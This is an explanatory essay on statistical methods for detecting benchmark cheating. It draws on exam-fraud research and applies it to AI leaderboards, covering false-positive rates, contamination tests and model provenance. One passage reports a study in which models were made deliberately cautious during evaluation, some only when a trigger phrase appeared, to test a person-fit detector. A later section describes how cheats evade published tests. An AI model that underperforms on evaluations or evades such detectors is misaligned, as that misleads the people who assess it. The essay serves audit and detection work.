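Rerunning a submission to check it can be expensive. At the list prices Cole and colleagues report, repeating Claude Fable 5.2's eight attempts at each of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks would cost about $22,000, not counting hardware. Maintainers could rerun a random sample of tasks for less, but they could then detect only larger discrepancies.

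An honest score can also change from one run to the next. For a model that passes about 70% of 500 tasks, chance could produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between two runs. The usual gap should be smaller, since the model will get the same result on many tasks in every run. If a developer claims 75% and the maintainers get 73%, the difference isn't evidence of fabrication. If the maintainers get 45% with the same model, settings and time limits, the developer should explain the gap.

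## How many honest companies and models would these tests accuse?

Suppose 10 of the 200 models on a leaderboard have cheated, and the organisers run a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the test flags 8 of the 10 cheating models and 9.5 of the 190 honest ones, so more than half of the models it flags are honest.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, b, which is the proportion of cheats among everyone tested:

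correct share = (b × power) / (b × power + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

Here b is 5%, and 46% of flags are correct. That share would be 94% if half of the models had cheated and 14% if only 1% had. The same flag would be much more likely to be correct on the obscure crypto exchanges of 2019, where fake volume seems to have been common, than in a market where faking is rare. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would also raise the correct share from 46% to 81%, if the power stayed the same.

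Nobody knows the base rate for most AI metrics, but an auditor who knows a test's error rates can estimate it from the number of flags:

estimated cheats = (flags − models × false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate)

With the average of 17.5 flags, the estimate is (17.5 − 10) / 0.75 = 10 models. Chance would typically move it by about four either way. An auditor could therefore have fairly good evidence that a leaderboard has a problem without knowing which models are responsible.

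### Failing one test out of five

Running more tests gives honest models more chances to fail. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, an honest model has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing them all and a 23% chance of failing at least one. About 43 of the 190 honest models would therefore fail at least one test. An investigator who ran all five tests but mentioned only the failures would also be reporting selectively.

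The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. At 1% each, the five tests together would flag about 4.9% of honest models. The correction also lowers each test's power. A test whose scores follow a bell curve and that has 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate has about 56% power at 1%.

A joint rule might instead require a model to fail at least two of the five tests, each of which still flags 5% of honest models. If the tests are independent, this rule flags only 2.3% of honest models. Tests often aren't independent, because one innocent cause can trigger several. For example, an honest exchange with unusually many trading algorithms could fail both a digit test and a rounding test. In the extreme case, where honest models fail all five tests or none, the joint rule still flags 5% of them. Measuring how often known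 honest cases fail the joint rule is safer than multiplying probabilities.

When there are many models, an investigator can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995:

1. Rank the N models' p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q / N, where q is the largest acceptable share of wrong flags.
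3. Find the largest k that is within its limit, and flag the models with the k smallest p-values.

With 200 models and q at 10%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and so on. If the eighth-smallest p-value is 0.003, which is within its limit of 0.004, and no larger p-value is within its own limit, the investigator flags the eight models with the smallest p-values. Over many such audits of independent models, at most 10% of flags should be wrong on average. A Bonferroni correction for 200 models would flag a model only if its p-value were below 0.00025, and the bell-curve test above would then catch only about 16% of cheats. Shihab and colleagues mention a 2026 method, FTD, that controls the false discovery rate when detecting training data.

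### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Statisticians have been developing tests for copied exam answers since at least the 1970s. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers instead. They combined two kinds of evidence, using Chicago pupils' answers to every question of a standardised test between 1993 and 2000.

The first was an unusual jump in scores. Gains from cheating tend to vanish the next year, so each class received a score of

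(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where ranks run from 0 to 1. A class that ranked 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next would score 1.86 out of a possible 2, while a class that ranked 0.5 both times would score 0.5.

The second was suspicious answers, which they measured in four ways:

- The least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions.
- The overall similarity of pupils' answers.
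- Large differences in that similarity from one question to another.
- Pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Jacob and Levitt first predicted each pupil's answers from past scores and background, so ten bright pupils who all got five easy questions right would not look suspicious.

An honest teacher can raise scores sharply by teaching brilliantly, or make pupils' answers more alike by spending months on fractions. But large score gains and similar answers were only weakly related in classes that were unlikely to have cheated. If they were unrelated, about 0.25% of honest classes would be in the top 5% on both measures. On any given subject test, a little over 1% of all classes reached that level. By this rough calculation, about a quarter of the flagged classes could have been honest. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classes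 each year, counting all four subject tests.

They also simulated cheating and good teaching. When a good teacher raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method flagged the class only 2% of the time. When a crude cheat produced the same gain, it flagged the class more than half the time. It mostly missed smaller frauds. If a teacher corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method flagged the class only 4% of the time.

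The best check came in spring 2002, when the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for retesting. They had to choose without the following year's scores, which didn't exist yet. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

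| Type of class | Classes | Change in reading on retest | Change in mathematics on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | −6.8 | Not retested |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | −2.3 (both subjects combined) | −2.3 (both subjects combined) |

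The last two groups were controls. Pupils knew the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. If either effect explained the losses, the classes with large gains and ordinary answers should have lost a lot too. In reading, no class in that group lost more than seven points, while over 80% of the most suspicious classes did.

The retest also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the clue that deserved the most weight. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more than others. Identical blocks of answers were a poor predictor, even though they look much more incriminating.

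Officials then investigated the 29 classes with the largest losses, examining erasures and visiting the schools. The Chicago Maroon reports that six teachers lost their jobs and three principals received reprimands. Six is a small number for 76 suspected classes, although some teachers who cheated presumably escaped for lack of proof.

### Matching answers and the rules for acting on them

Tests for copying between pupils count matching answers. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, explain that most of these indices compare the number of matches, M, with the number expected if nobody copied. In one common form, the calculation is

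z = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

where πᵢ is the probability that the two pupils would give the same answer to question i by chance. The indices differ mainly in how they estimate πᵢ, for example from each pupil's ability and the popularity of each answer.

Suppose two honest pupils have a 40% chance of matching on each of 50 questions. They should match on about 20, and the probability of 34 or more matches is about 1 in 17,000. That many matches would be strong evidence of copying if a supervisor had already seen one pupil looking at the other's paper. But 1,000 honest pupils form 499,500 pairs, so about 29 pairs would match that closely by chance. *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection* therefore divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs.

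Correcting for the number of pairs doesn't help if πᵢ is wrong. Romero and colleagues point out that pupils with similar educations tend to give similar answers, and that a wrong model of how pupils respond can lead to wrong conclusions. They say an index should only raise flags. In Colombia, when an exam room has too many flags, everyone in it retakes the exam under stricter supervision. This inconveniences honest pupils but doesn't label any of them as cheats.

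The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012) recommends that U.S. states use several methods, limit false detections, and name a pupil or school only where strong evidence justifies further investigation. It also recommends that the accused learn what the allegation is and whether it came from a statistical test, that they be able to appeal, and that states decide when to hand an investigation to a third party to avoid conflicts of interest.

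Statistics can sometimes be enough to justify a step milder than an accusation. According to Caveon, a company that sells exam security, some courts have accepted similarities between test-takers' answers as credible evidence of misconduct and upheld the use of statistics to police the SAT and ACT. Leaderboard operators could likewise mark a flagged score as provisional and rerun the model before saying anything about its developer.

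### Exam statistics for language models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether a developer built one model from another. It gives both models the same prompts, measures how often they produce the same token, and compares that rate with the rates for pairs of unrelated models. If the suspect pair agreed on 60% of 1,000 prompts and an unrelated pair agreed on 50%, the difference would be about 4.5 standard errors. But independent developers who trained on much the same data might also produce similar models.

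Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a "person-fit" statistic, which is close to Jacob and Levitt's best clue. They first estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 models. The probability that a model passes a question is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If θ is 0 and a is 1, the model passes an easy question (b = −2) 88% of the time and a hard one (b = 2) 12% of the time. It would pass the easy question and fail the hard one in 78% of cases, but do the reverse in only 1.4%. Both patterns give one pass out of two, so the total score would not reveal the odd one.

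The team then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Person-fit caught 90% of runs in which models were this cautious only in their weakest category, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary safe one. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest, and at least one of the two tests caught 94–97% of runs of each type.

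The false-positive rate was 10% because the team set the cutoff to flag the oddest tenth of 171 ordinary models. Flagging a model that fails either test can only raise that rate. With a 10% false-positive rate and 90% power, person-fit would flag 9 cheats and 19 honest models on the 200-model leaderboard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether the tests would catch a model trained to evade them.

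*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) adapted a check for exam questions that favour one group of pupils, comparing each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the paraphrases were harder. Models that researchers had deliberately contaminated showed roughly the same gap. Without a clean model for comparison, the test would have flagged the honest models as contaminated too, and neither a Bonferroni correction nor false-discovery control would have prevented this.

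With that comparison, the method caught 62–86% of models trained on the original test questions but none of those trained on the paraphrases. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on legitimate material, but with so small a sample, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

Xiao and Cheng then checked 47 public models on four benchmarks, a total of 188 cases. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about nine of these even if every model were clean. They counted a case as corroborated only if a comparison with newly written questions agreed, and three cases met that standard.

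Shihab and colleagues propose a useful precaution against errors like the one with HellaSwag. Before testing a model, an auditor checks whether a program that sees only the text can tell the suspect questions from the comparison questions. If it can, the comparison is unreliable. In one of their audits, all six comparisons failed this check.

### The main tests compared

| Test | Data needed | Ground truth | Measured false-positive rate | Commonest innocent explanation |
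|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and sizes of crypto trades | Individual trades | Leaked self-trades from one exchange | Not measured | Different kinds of customer |
| Timing of posts | Time of each post | None | Not measured | Outages and changed schedules |
| Lockstep stars | Each star's account and time | One malware campaign | Not measured | A class or a crowd of newcomers |
| Tracing agent payments | Wallets, amounts and times | None | Not measured | A company paying for its customers' agents |
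| Trading volume against web visits | Both totals | None | Not measured | Customers who don't use the website |
| Question order | Token probabilities | Deliberately contaminated model | 14 of 57 MMLU files | The order has a pattern |
| Completing a question | The model's continuations | Problems newer than the models | 0% with 60% shown; 6.2% with 80% shown | A predictable ending |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and unseen questions | Models with public training data | From 0 of 16 to 6 of 15 | The two sets differ in style |
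| Fresh questions | The model's answers | Deliberately contaminated models | Not measured | The new questions test something else |
| Planted markers | The owner's secret phrases | Deliberately contaminated models | Not measured; under one in a million by calculation | Chance |
| Unusual voters | Each user's votes | 50 users chosen by hand | 1 of 25 | Minority tastes |
| Identity of an API's model | Replies from the API and a trusted copy | APIs presumed honest and simulated swaps | 0.2–6.9% | The provider's own settings |
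| Reading trajectories | A full record of each attempt | 39 attempts labelled by hand | Not measured | A shortcut taken in good faith |
| Person-fit | Answers to each question | Models told to act cautiously | 10% by design | An unusual mix of strengths |

None of the first five tests, which concern activity, has a measured false-positive rate, because researchers lack cases they know to be honest. Contamination tests are easier to check because researchers can train a model themselves or use one with public training data. Even then, a rate from one setting may not apply in another, as the range for dataset inference shows. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still a more reliable basis than statistics for claims about a benchmark's integrity.

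The table lists only the most common innocent explanation. For crypto trades, for example, Aloosh and Li also mention stealth trading, in which investors break up large orders to hide their plans. This can produce odd trade sizes without any fake volume.

### What happens once a test is public

Once a test is published, cheats can learn what to avoid. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, a teacher who corrected six consecutive answers for half the class was caught in just under 60% of cases. Scattering the corrections across the test cut this to 34%. A developer can similarly defeat Xiao and Cheng's main comparison by training on paraphrases.

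Evasion also makes the remaining flags less trustworthy. If cheats on the 200-model leaderboard learn to avoid the test and its power falls from 80% to 20%, it flags only 2 of them but still flags 9.5 honest models. The share of flags that are correct drops from 46% to 17%. Publication may also deter cheating. If half the cheats stopped and the others didn't adapt, the test would flag 4 cheats and about 10 honest models. Flags would again be less reliable, though the leaderboard would have fewer cheats.

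Keeping the rules secret, as Artemis does with its filter for agent payments, keeps a test effective for longer. But outsiders then can't measure the false-positive rate, and an accused company can't show that an ordinary business practice caused the flag. The auditor could also secretly change the rules to spare a client. Secret rules might be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but they are a poor basis for a public accusation.

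An auditor doesn't have to keep everything secret, however. Chicago's pupils could know that a retest was possible without knowing its questions, and DyePack's method is public, though each benchmark owner keeps its own phrases secret. An AI auditor could publish the method, the cutoff and the error rates on known cases while keeping the specific prompts or tasks secret. After making an accusation, it could show them to the accused or a third party, and replace them before the next audit.

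Tests also differ in how hard they are to evade. A forger can make fake figures match Benford's law with almost no effort. But a model can do well on fresh questions under supervision only if it is able to answer them, even if its developer knows exactly how the test works.
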